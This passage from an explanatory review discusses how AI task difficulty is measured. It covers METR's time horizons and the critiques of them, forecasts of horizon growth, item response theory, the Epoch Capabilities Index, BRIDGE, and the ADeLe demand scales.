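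It isn't clear why the stretch is flat. It may have to do with how models work, or with which tasks METR happened to collect at those lengths. If the choice of tasks is the reason, the curve could have another flat or steep stretch among the newer, longer tasks, beyond 30 hours. A small improvement in a model would raise the horizon a lot where the curve is flat, while even real progress would barely change it where the curve is steep.

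### Which success rate to use

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. When Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range, some commentators said it had broken the graph. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI, and a graph based on 50% success doesn't address it.

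He is right for anyone who wants to hand a job to a model without checking the result. The model in the worked example has a horizon of 4 hours at a 50% success rate, but 8 minutes at 95% and little more than 1 minute at 99%. His objection affects the growth rate much less. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 204 days at 80%, almost the same as the 207 days at 50%.

One reason for choosing 50% is that measurement errors shift the horizon less there than at higher success rates. With a slope of 0.6, halving a task's length raises the chance of success by about 15 percentage points near 50%, but by only about 3 near 95%. A small error in a measured success rate therefore changes a 95% horizon a lot, and a few faulty tasks that no one can pass would be enough to ruin the estimate. Kwa and colleagues say they don't have enough tasks to measure horizons at such high success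 rates, so the 8 minutes in the example is inferred from the curve, and METR could not confirm it.

Models mostly pass or fail a given task consistently, so much of the unreliability in a 50% success rate comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance on each task. Among tasks at the horizon length, a model nearly always gets some right and nearly always gets others wrong. This helps users who can tell the two kinds apart. It also means that length leaves out much of what makes a task difficult for a model.

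The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* claims that the 50% horizon understates models' abilities because people fail long tasks too. The curve fitted to METR's human baseliners gives them a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks and, if it holds that far, about 3% on month-long ones. The post therefore argues against requiring a 50% success rate before calling a model human-level at those lengths. It proposes using the longest task at which the model is still more reliable than the baseliners. In the post's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but beat the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. On these trends, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

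The new horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses people's, so a small change in slope can move it a long way when the curves are almost parallel. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1 hour and a slope of 0.4, and a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. The curves cross at 64 hours, where both succeed about 8% of the time. If the model's slope were 0.5 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, they would cross at 1,024 hours. If the slopes were equal, the curves would never cross, and the model would be ahead at every length. Ordinary-looking data can therefore produce a horizon of 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

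The post also allows for the baseliners' weak incentives. Assuming that growth keeps accelerating, it predicts that models will beat the baseliners at all task lengths by 2 September 2026. If people actually succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks, the date moves to April 2027, a modest change of seven months. But the post acknowledges that Opus 4.5 had already effectively matched the baseliners' slope, long before either date.

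The post makes a good case that 50% isn't the human success rate on long tasks, and that reading "below 50%" as "worse than people" therefore underrates the models. This doesn't show that METR's horizons are too short, because METR never defined them relative to human success rates.

### Whether length is a scale of difficulty at all

A more basic objection is that length is the wrong scale, whatever success rate is chosen. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, yet it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring enormous numbers and talking a head of state out of a war are difficult in such different ways that the post doubts any single unit can measure the difficulty of all three.

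The post's second argument is that benchmarks may make models look more capable than they are because of the kinds of tasks they include. METR's tasks have precise instructions and solutions that software can check. Such tasks tend to be easier than open-ended ones, and developers can train models on them directly.

In the comments, one reader compares METR's trend to scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training, and argues that these have been useful even though nobody derived them from first principles. Another reader responds to the post's criticism that horizons don't describe differences between people, arguing that working memory limits people and that if models have far more of it, their abilities will depend on something else. The post's author accepts that a strange proxy can still predict well but sees little evidence that this one predicts the most important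 skills, such as inventing better machine learning methods. One of Kwa's co-authors objects that the paper did test how far its results carry over to other tasks, and the post's author replies that those tests were narrow.

The data support a limited version of METR's position. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human working time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rate. This is a strong relationship, so length almost certainly has something to do with difficulty for models. But it holds for software tasks of a certain kind, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found only a weak relation for video understanding and for a broad range of paid work.

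*Think Fast* (2026) tested whether a model has one time horizon or many. It measured the horizons of models answering without a written chain of thought, first on all benchmarks together and then on each one separately. The separate horizons mostly fell within a factor of ten of the model's overall horizon, which the paper interprets as support for using a single horizon. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, equal to almost two years of progress if horizons double every seven months. The horizons also tended to be longer on benchmarks with longer tasks, so they may partly reflect the choice of benchmark rather than the model.

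### How forecasters use horizons

Forecasters pick a task length that would matter, such as a month of work, and extend the trend to estimate when models will reach it. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate that models will reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The date when models reach a time horizon of one month of work depends heavily on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month. Models would reach a month in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon matters about as much. At the faster rate, its 95% interval gives dates from July 2026 to August 2027. Horizons at 80% success are five times shorter, so requiring that success rate adds another 2.3 doublings.

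Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. In January, the best 50% horizon was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Weeks later Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative. The interval around that one measurement was too wide to refute her forecast, but in May Mythos Preview scored roughly 16 hours, already above the 15-hour bottom of her range with more than half the year left.

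Some forecasters estimate horizons without testing models on long tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, used a version of the index from inside Anthropic to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method gets around the shortage of long tasks, but it assumes that the old relation between index and horizon still holds where no one has checked it. Naam objects that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter.

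Forecast dates depend most on whether the doubling time is assumed to stay constant. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up so much of the spending on computing that developers can no longer expand it as quickly. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, instead assumed that each doubling would come faster than the one before. The group has called METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", in a passage that Witkin quotes.

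If the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months, a constant doubling time brings it to a year of work (about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings) after 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there after 21 months. Reaching a century of work takes 55 months under the first assumption and 31 under the second. Under the second, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, the sum of 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on. The two forecasts differ so little over the first year that a year of data would hardly distinguish them, although only the second has an end point.

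The data available so far can't settle whether the doubling time of time horizons is constant or getting shorter. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared a constant doubling time with an accelerating curve on METR's 50% horizons, using a standard score that penalizes the more complicated curve. The constant doubling time got a weight of 0.55 and the accelerating curve 0.45. On the post's own human-relative horizon, the accelerating curve got 0.99 and the constant doubling time 0.01, but this result changed a good deal depending on which early models were left out.

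People have also declared the matter settled too early. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s accelerating line, which put the horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of only 27 minutes. By Naam's account, Mythos Preview then reached 4 hours in early 2026, only months behind the line. But the line kept rising, and by November 2026 it was at tasks that take people months, while Todd's estimate for the best available models was less than a quarter of one month.

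## Difficulty inferred from which models succeed and fail

Evaluators can also infer difficulty from the models' own results, without involving people. The simplest way is to rank tasks by how many models fail them. But this ranking is misleading when different models attempt different tasks, because a task that only strong models have tried will look easier than it is. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, avoids this problem by accounting for the ability of the models that attempted each task.

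### Working out difficulty from a table of results

IRT starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each task and the results in the cells. The one-parameter formula, also called the Rasch model, gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty b. It assumes that the model's chance of passing, p, is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In this formula, a model's chance of passing a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. The natural logarithm of the odds of passing equals θ − b. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, whereas IRT estimates difficulty from which models pass and fail.

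Here is a small made-up example, in which three models attempt three tasks 20 times each. The cells give the number of passes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Model C | 18 | 15 | 10 |

Model A passes task 1 ten times and fails it ten times, so its odds of passing are 1. Since ln 1 is 0, A's ability equals the difficulty of task 1. On task 2, A passes 5 times and fails 15 times, so its odds are one third. The natural logarithm of one third is −1.1, so task 2 is 1.1 units harder than task 1. On task 3, A's odds are one ninth, so task 3 is 2.2 units harder than task 1. The same calculation down the first column puts model B's ability 1.1 units above A's and model C's 2.2 units above A's.

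Those five results determine all the gaps, so the other four cells can be used to test the formula. For example, model B is 1.1 units below the difficulty of task 3, so the formula predicts a 25% pass rate, and the model passed 5 of 20 attempts. Real tables don't fit this neatly, so software searches for the values that best fit the whole table.

The table determines the gaps between the tasks' difficulties but not the zero point. We can set the difficulty of task 1 to zero, which puts the tasks at 0, 1.1 and 2.2, or to 100, which puts them at 100, 101.1 and 102.2. The predictions are identical because the models' abilities also rise by 100, which cancels when we subtract difficulty from ability. Researchers therefore choose a zero by convention. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) sets the models' average ability to zero, which in the example puts the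 tasks at −1.1, 0 and 1.1. If we then drop model A from the table, the average ability of B and C becomes the new zero and the tasks move to −1.65, −0.55 and 0.55. Every task now looks 0.55 units easier, although no task has changed.

The example also shows why IRT is better than counting passes. Suppose only model C attempts a fourth task, and it passes 15 times out of 20. The fourth task then has a pass rate of 75%, compared with 50% for task 2 across all three models. But C's pass rate on task 2 is also 75%, so the two tasks are equally difficult. Missing attempts like these are normal in real data. Krsteski and Meyer's table of 415,470 results covers only about a tenth of the possible pairs of agents and tasks.

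The two-parameter formula adds a slope, a, for each task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope, or discrimination, determines how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. If it is zero, results on the task provide no information about ability. Including slopes also makes the unit of ability and difficulty arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged.

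### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI uses the two-parameter formula to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as one task and uses a model's score in place of the chance of passing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so the index can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even if they have few benchmarks in common.

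In the published index, the scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a value means nothing by itself and that scores can shift as new results arrive, even for models with no new results. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5 and a bigger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index now also gives a range of plausible values for each model, using a Bayesian method that Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

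Benchmarks get difficulties on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with 150 should score 59% and 72%. So ARC-AGI is harder for the weaker model and WeirdML is harder for the stronger one. When slopes differ, difficulty values alone don't determine which of two tasks is harder, because the answer can depend on the model.

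Giving each model a single ability score hides differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. Software tasks are therefore harder for Astra than for Fable, the reverse of what you would expect from the overall scores.

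Ho and colleagues think the index probably *overstates* the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most of the scores lie where the curve is almost flat. With a slope of 1, a model 5 units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.7%, and a model 6 units below should score 0.2%. It is hard to tell from scores this close together how far the benchmark's difficulty is above a model's ability. As long as the difficulty estimate stays too high, the index will also overstate the ability of a model that starts to do well on the benchmark.

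### Whether the same tasks are hard for people

The difficulties that Kordi and colleagues inferred correlate mostly weakly with human measures, but they held for Qwen3 models, which weren't used in the estimates. Those models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. When the researchers trained models on one tenth at a time, the models improved most on questions of neighboring difficulty and sometimes got worse at questions of very different difficulty.

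The highest correlation between difficulty inferred from model results and any human-based measure was 0.56, for answer length on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the correlation with answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. But neither answer length nor school grade directly measures how well people do on the questions. A weak correlation could therefore mean that people and models find different questions hard, or that these are poor measures of difficulty for people too.

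To tell which, we need people's actual results. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) collected contestants' scores on 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Experts had rated the problems 7, 8 or 9 for difficulty, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the contestants' scores. But the accuracy of six language models was about the same at all three levels. On these problems, at least, the ratings were a good measure of difficulty for people but did not predict which problems the models would solve.

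The models were GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. An automatic grader that agrees with human graders 86% of the time marked their answers. The Putnam problems also cover only the top of the rating scale. On two benchmarks with a wider range of competition problems, ratings did correlate moderately with model accuracy. The ratings may therefore separate problems that are easy for a model from hard ones, but not hard ones from very hard ones. The comparison needs repeating with the far stronger models that now exist.

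Difficulty can also be estimated from a model's internal activity while it reads a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple formulas called linear probes to do this for 60 models. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics contest for school students, the probes' estimates had a rank correlation of up to 0.88 with difficulty for the students. On GSM8K, where difficulty was measured from language models' results, the best probe reached only 0.58. This suggests that models represent what is hard for people better than what is hard for models, though the difference between the two sets of problems could also explain the gap.

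Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed that problem by using the AMC questions for both. The probes again estimated difficulty for students well (0.83 to 0.87), but the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). For GPT-OSS-20B, the latter figure fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the reasoning setting went from low to high. The correlation between the difficulty the probe predicted for the model and difficulty for students also fell, from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

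Part of the gap between the two kinds of probe probably comes from the data. A simple formula that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 when predicting difficulty for students, so much of that difficulty can be predicted from the wording. The success rate of GPT-OSS-20B is also a noisy target because it comes from only five attempts per problem. Even so, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than difficulty for students did at every reasoning setting, which suggests that the two kinds of difficulty overlap only partly.

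These correlations compare only the order of the tasks, so they can't show whether difficulty is overestimated or underestimated. The correlation would be perfect whether every task were ten times as hard for models as for people or ten times as easy. To determine the direction of the error, we need to measure both difficulties in the same unit.

### Converting inferred difficulty into human time

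Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that unit in *BRIDGE*. They fitted the two-parameter formula to models' results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and had results for 51% of the model-task pairs. They expected difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. If models' abilities and the logarithm of the time horizon both rise steadily from year to year, the two should rise in proportion.

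For METR's tasks, the relationship between inferred difficulty and the logarithm of human time was close to a straight line (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a task two units harder than a 30-minute one should take people about two and a half hours (30 × 2.26² = 153 minutes). Researchers can then use this line to estimate how long any task takes people from models' results alone.

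The estimate for a single task can still be far off. If METR's tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, an R² of 0.81 would mean a typical error of about a factor of 4.

Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on two benchmarks that already had human times. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with each of the annotators' time bands. On Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and twice the time of the first person or team to solve the challenge, although R² was only 0.45. Together, these figures suggest that the tested challenges took people fairly similar times, in which case guessing the same time for all of them would often have been accurate to within a factor of two. A version of the method that used plain success rates instead of IRT gave times that were much too short on both benchmarks,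 because it ignored which models had attempted which tasks.

Difficulty estimates seem to change little when results are missing at random. When Liu and colleagues randomly deleted 70% of the data, the new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. But the gaps in real tables of results are not random, because evaluators tend to run new models on new benchmarks and leave out the old ones.

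BRIDGE also estimates time horizons, which double about every six months. Liu and colleagues present this as independent support for METR's trend. It is partly independent, since the model abilities are estimated from more benchmarks than METR's, but they are converted into hours using METR's human times, so any error in those times carries over. The lengths of the horizons agree less well than their growth rates. BRIDGE estimates a 50% horizon of roughly two hours for the best model, and it ranks Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Two hours is less than half of METR's figure for Opus 4.5, though still inside METR's wide confidence interval.

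BRIDGE is less useful for testing the claim of underestimation than its common unit suggests. Its line goes through the middle of METR's tasks, so models' difficulty and human time agree on average there by construction, and only departures from the line are informative. Models' horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. For a 6-minute task of this kind, BRIDGE's software-based line would therefore predict that people need between 4 and 10 hours. Timing people would reveal that the task has a special obstacle for models, but someone who trusted the prediction and skipped the timing because it is expensive would miss this.

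### Predicting difficulty before any model has tried the task

IRT requires results from running agents, which is expensive on long tasks, so Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty from the task description alone. They first used the one-parameter formula to infer the difficulty of 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks from the results of 497 agents. Then they fitted a formula to predict those difficulties from features that take little computation.

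The most useful single kind of feature was entropy, which measures how evenly a language model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out reasoning about each task, then ran a small model over that text and recorded its entropy at each token. They estimate that the whole procedure uses about 4 million tokens for a benchmark of 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running agents ten times on each task.

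The predictions were weak. The rank correlation with the inferred difficulty was 0.09 for the length of the description, 0.19 for entropy and 0.40 for all the features together. The correlation fell to 0.23 on a benchmark that was not used to train the formula. In a variant of the test, the formula identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time, or 60% when the benchmark was new, compared with 50% for random guessing. The formula could help someone choose which candidate tasks to try first, but they would still need to try the tasks to find out how difficult they are.

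Krsteski and Meyer also show how such a method can look better than it is. A common score, AUC, measures how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they gave every task the same difficulty, which gives no information about the tasks, the AUC was still 0.715. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so knowing which agent made an attempt is enough to predict many of the results.

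They separately compared difficulty with human working time on 1,676 tasks, using the difficulty inferred from actual results rather than the predictions made in advance. The rank correlation was 0.42 on held-out tasks, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 2.4. This relation is much looser than the one BRIDGE found. Most of these tasks must come from outside METR's collection, which is far smaller, and they may cover a narrower range of times. A strong correlation is easier to get when times range from a second to 30 hours. BRIDGE's line may not fit other tasks as well as it fits METR's.

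### Obstacles that every model shares

Difficulty inferred from models' results reflects whatever makes models fail, including demands that people don't face. This is an advantage over human working time, which misses those demands. But a table of which models succeed on which tasks can't show why a task is difficult.

If task 2 in the three-model example had confusing instructions that cut every model's odds of passing to a third of what they were, its column would change from 5, 10 and 15 passes to 2, 5 and 10, the same as task 3's. Task 3 may be hard because it needs a long chain of inference, while task 2 needs only clearer instructions, yet IRT would give them the same difficulty and the same perfect fit. If the instructions had affected only one model, the formula would have fitted badly and someone might have investigated, but an obstacle that affects all the models equally doesn't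 worsen the fit.

The problem is worse if every task has the obstacle, as might happen when all of them require reading a screen. The odds of success then fall to a third throughout the table. The tasks look 1.1 units harder if the evaluator sets the average ability to zero, but the models look 1.1 units weaker instead if the evaluator sets the average difficulty to zero, and the choice between the two is arbitrary. An evaluator can find such an obstacle by removing it and running the models again, or by adding solvers it doesn't affect, such as people. Adding more models of the same kind won't help, and even thousands of rows provide less information than they seem to if many of the models descend from the same few and have inherited the same weaknesses.

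A faulty task also looks hard, because models fail it. One SWE-bench Verified task in Krsteski and Meyer's data has a success rate of 9%, which places it among the hardest tenth of that benchmark, but an OpenAI audit found that its description leaves out information the solver needs. Its difficulty had been predicted in advance to be close to average, so a large gap between predicted and inferred difficulty may help identify faulty tasks.

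When every model fails every attempt at a task, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty, because any high enough value fits the failures equally well. Software still returns an estimate, but it depends on assumptions built into the fitting. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. The method therefore gives the least information about tasks just beyond what current models can do, even though forecasters most want to know whether models are close to solving those.

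## Difficulty as a profile of demands

Someone has to read a task and rate what it demands to find out why it is difficult, because a table of passes and failures can't show this. A benchmark can contain thousands of questions, so researchers now have language models do the rating.

An early demand profile by Moros-Daval and colleagues concentrated on language. They had GPT-4 rate questions on 11 features, such as negation, vocabulary, references to time and the amount of reasoning involved. In their example, a question about a threatened knight in chess scores 2 for reasoning and 0.2 for vocabulary, while a request to define "sesquipedalian" scores 0 for reasoning and 0.7 for vocabulary. They used the features to predict the share of models that fail each question. On MMLU, a large set of academic exam questions, the features accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation in that share. On the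 LSAT, the American law school admission test, the predictions were slightly worse than predicting the average difficulty for every question (R² = −0.07). LSAT questions may be hard mainly because of their logic, which features of the language would mostly miss.

### The scales and their levels

All three researchers then joined a larger group that added scales for knowledge and wrote detailed rubrics. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in 2026, rate every question on 18 scales:

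- Eleven scales cover general abilities: attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, judging what one does and doesn't know, understanding other minds, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning.
- Five cover knowledge: everyday, formal (such as mathematics), natural science, social science and applied science.
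- Atypicality (how unfamiliar the question is) and volume (how much time it takes) cover what the group calls extraneous demands.

This method therefore includes human working time as one of its 18 scales. It also records unguessability, or how unlikely a blind guess is to be right.

Each scale has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o receives the rubric for one scale along with one question, reasons step by step, and then rates the question with a whole number. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Rating every question on every scale produces about 290,000 ratings.

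Zhou and colleagues base the levels on how rare success is among people. At level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who gets the answer right. If a share *q* of people can answer correctly, the chance that nobody in the group can is (1 − *q*) raised to the power 10^*l*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a share of 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3 and about 3 people in 100,000 at level 5. Although a model assigns the levels, they describe difficulty for humans.

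In one question in the collection, Miranda proportionally enlarges a picture that is 4 cm wide and 6 cm long to a width of 10 cm. The solver has to pick the new length from ten choices. Human raters and GPT-4o both rated the question 2 for formal knowledge, its highest level on any scale. The other levels below are illustrative.

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal knowledge | 2 | The solver has to know what "proportionally" means in geometry |
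| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | The solver sets up a ratio and calculates 6 × 10 / 4 = 15 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | The text is short and uses everyday words |
| Volume | 1 | The work takes a minute or so |
| Natural science knowledge | 0 | The question needs no facts about nature |

Taken literally, a level of 2 means that between 3% and 26% of people could meet the demand. That seems low for a school exercise. The raters probably followed the rubric's descriptions without thinking about shares of the population, so the levels are better read as a ranking of demands than as percentages of people.

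### From ratings to an ability on each scale

To measure a model's logical reasoning, we would like to plot its success rate against the level of logical reasoning that questions demand. But a question rated 2 for logic may also be rated 5 for natural science, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence about its logic. Covering every combination of six levels on 19 scales would take 6^19 questions, or about 600 trillion.

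Zhou and colleagues instead count a question towards a scale's curve only if the question has no higher level on any other scale. The Miranda question counts towards the formal knowledge curve at level 2, but they would leave it out if it also needed level 3 spatial reasoning.

They then fit an S-shaped curve like METR's, with the demand level in place of the logarithm of time. A model's ability is the level at which it passes half of the questions. A model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1 passes 88% of questions at level 2, 73% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 27% at level 5, so a user who wants reliable answers should stay well below level 4.

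Repeating this for every scale gives the model an ability profile. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports profiles for 15 models. Performance on knowledge depended strongly on the models' size and training, while models trained to reason did better at logic, abstraction and understanding people. Separate scores are useful because a model can be much stronger in one ability than in another. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated one question about osteopathic treatment of the spine 5 for applied science knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly. Success on many such questions raises a model's score for knowledge without changing its score for logic.

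Ability estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues plot abilities on axes that run to 8, but no question has a level above 5. When a model passes more than half of the level 5 questions, its estimated ability is above 5, where there is no data, so the estimate depends partly on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. METR has the same problem with models that pass most of its long tasks.

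### How well the ratings predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. (Two captions in the paper's supplement swap the last two figures, but its other tables match the order given here.) The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 2.4 percentage points on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks. Each model has its own predictor, so differences in strength between models can't inflate these scores as they did the AUC in Krsteski and Meyer's test.

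Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, "even on tasks that are unfamiliar". The figure is probably GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, which was 0.881, and not a share of correct predictions or a result for unfamiliar tasks. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3, did the ratings, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o and only 0.67 for the stronger o1.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On familiar tasks, predictions from that single rating had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the full set of scales. On new benchmarks the gap was much smaller, at 0.70 against 0.75, and the five most informative scales plus unguessability reached 0.74. Most of the 18 scales therefore add very little when predicting success on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping them because different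 scales matter for different families of models, and a short list chosen on today's benchmarks may fail on future ones.

The random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's past results, without using the ability profile. To test whether the profile itself predicts success, Zhou and colleagues subtracted each demand from the model's ability on that scale, converted each difference into a probability with the logistic formula, and averaged the probabilities, with the chance of guessing right as one more term.

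The choice of average affects the result. Suppose a model is 2 levels above the demand on two scales and 2 levels below it on a third. The probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12. Their arithmetic mean is 0.63, but their geometric mean is only 0.45, because it lets strengths make up for much less of the weakness. A formula between the two gave the best results, with an average AUC of 0.76. That is respectable for a method with so little fitting, but clearly worse than the random forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks.

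### Whether a model is a fair rater

Zhou and colleagues checked the ratings with the Delphi method, in which people first rate separately and then work towards a consensus. They used an agreement index on which 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than between random ratings. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the consensus. Agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

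Easy cases raise these figures, since it is obvious, for example, that an algebra problem requires no understanding of other minds. Still, GPT-4o seems to apply the rubrics about as well as the people did. It was also consistent, with an index of 0.92 when the researchers shuffled the answer choices in 200 questions and had it rate them again.

The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number for the claim that difficulty is underestimated. Zhou and colleagues looked for questions on which GPT-4o and the human consensus differed by at least two levels, and GPT-4o's rating was higher in every case they found. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for applied science knowledge, while people gave it a 0, perhaps because they counted it as natural science. However, the search covered only the scale with the highest level for each question,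 where overrating is most likely to turn up. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o overrates demands compared with people, but they show no sign that it underrates them.

GPT-4o rates the questions and is also one of the models tested, so its own profile will be wrong if it misjudges the questions it is going to fail. Zhou and colleagues calculated the correlation between its disagreements with people and its failures, found an average of −0.06 over the 18 scales, and concluded that there was little or no association. But the correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied science knowledge. The human check covered 900 cases, apparently 50 per scale. With 50 cases, about one of the 18 correlations should be above 0.28 or below −0.28 by chance, but five were.

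On familiar tasks, DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted GPT-4o's successes almost as well as GPT-4o's own ratings did (0.876 against 0.881), so the predictions don't depend on a model's special insight into itself. However, this comparison can't detect a blind spot that both models share.

### What existing benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues also used the scales to examine the public dispute over whether language models can reason. Some benchmarks seem to show that they can, and others that they can't. *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. The table gives the typical levels of nine such benchmarks on the scales for logic, quantity and abstraction, and lists the other demands that stand out.

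| Benchmark | Reasoning levels | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Low | Few |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 2 to 3 | Formal knowledge |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | About 3 | Science knowledge, judging what one knows |
| SuperGPQA (questions from hundreds of fields) | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
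| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied puzzles) | 3 to 4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | Mostly 4 | Formal knowledge |
| RIMO-P (olympiad proofs) | Mostly 4 | Verbal expression, comprehension |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Formal knowledge, volume, atypicality |

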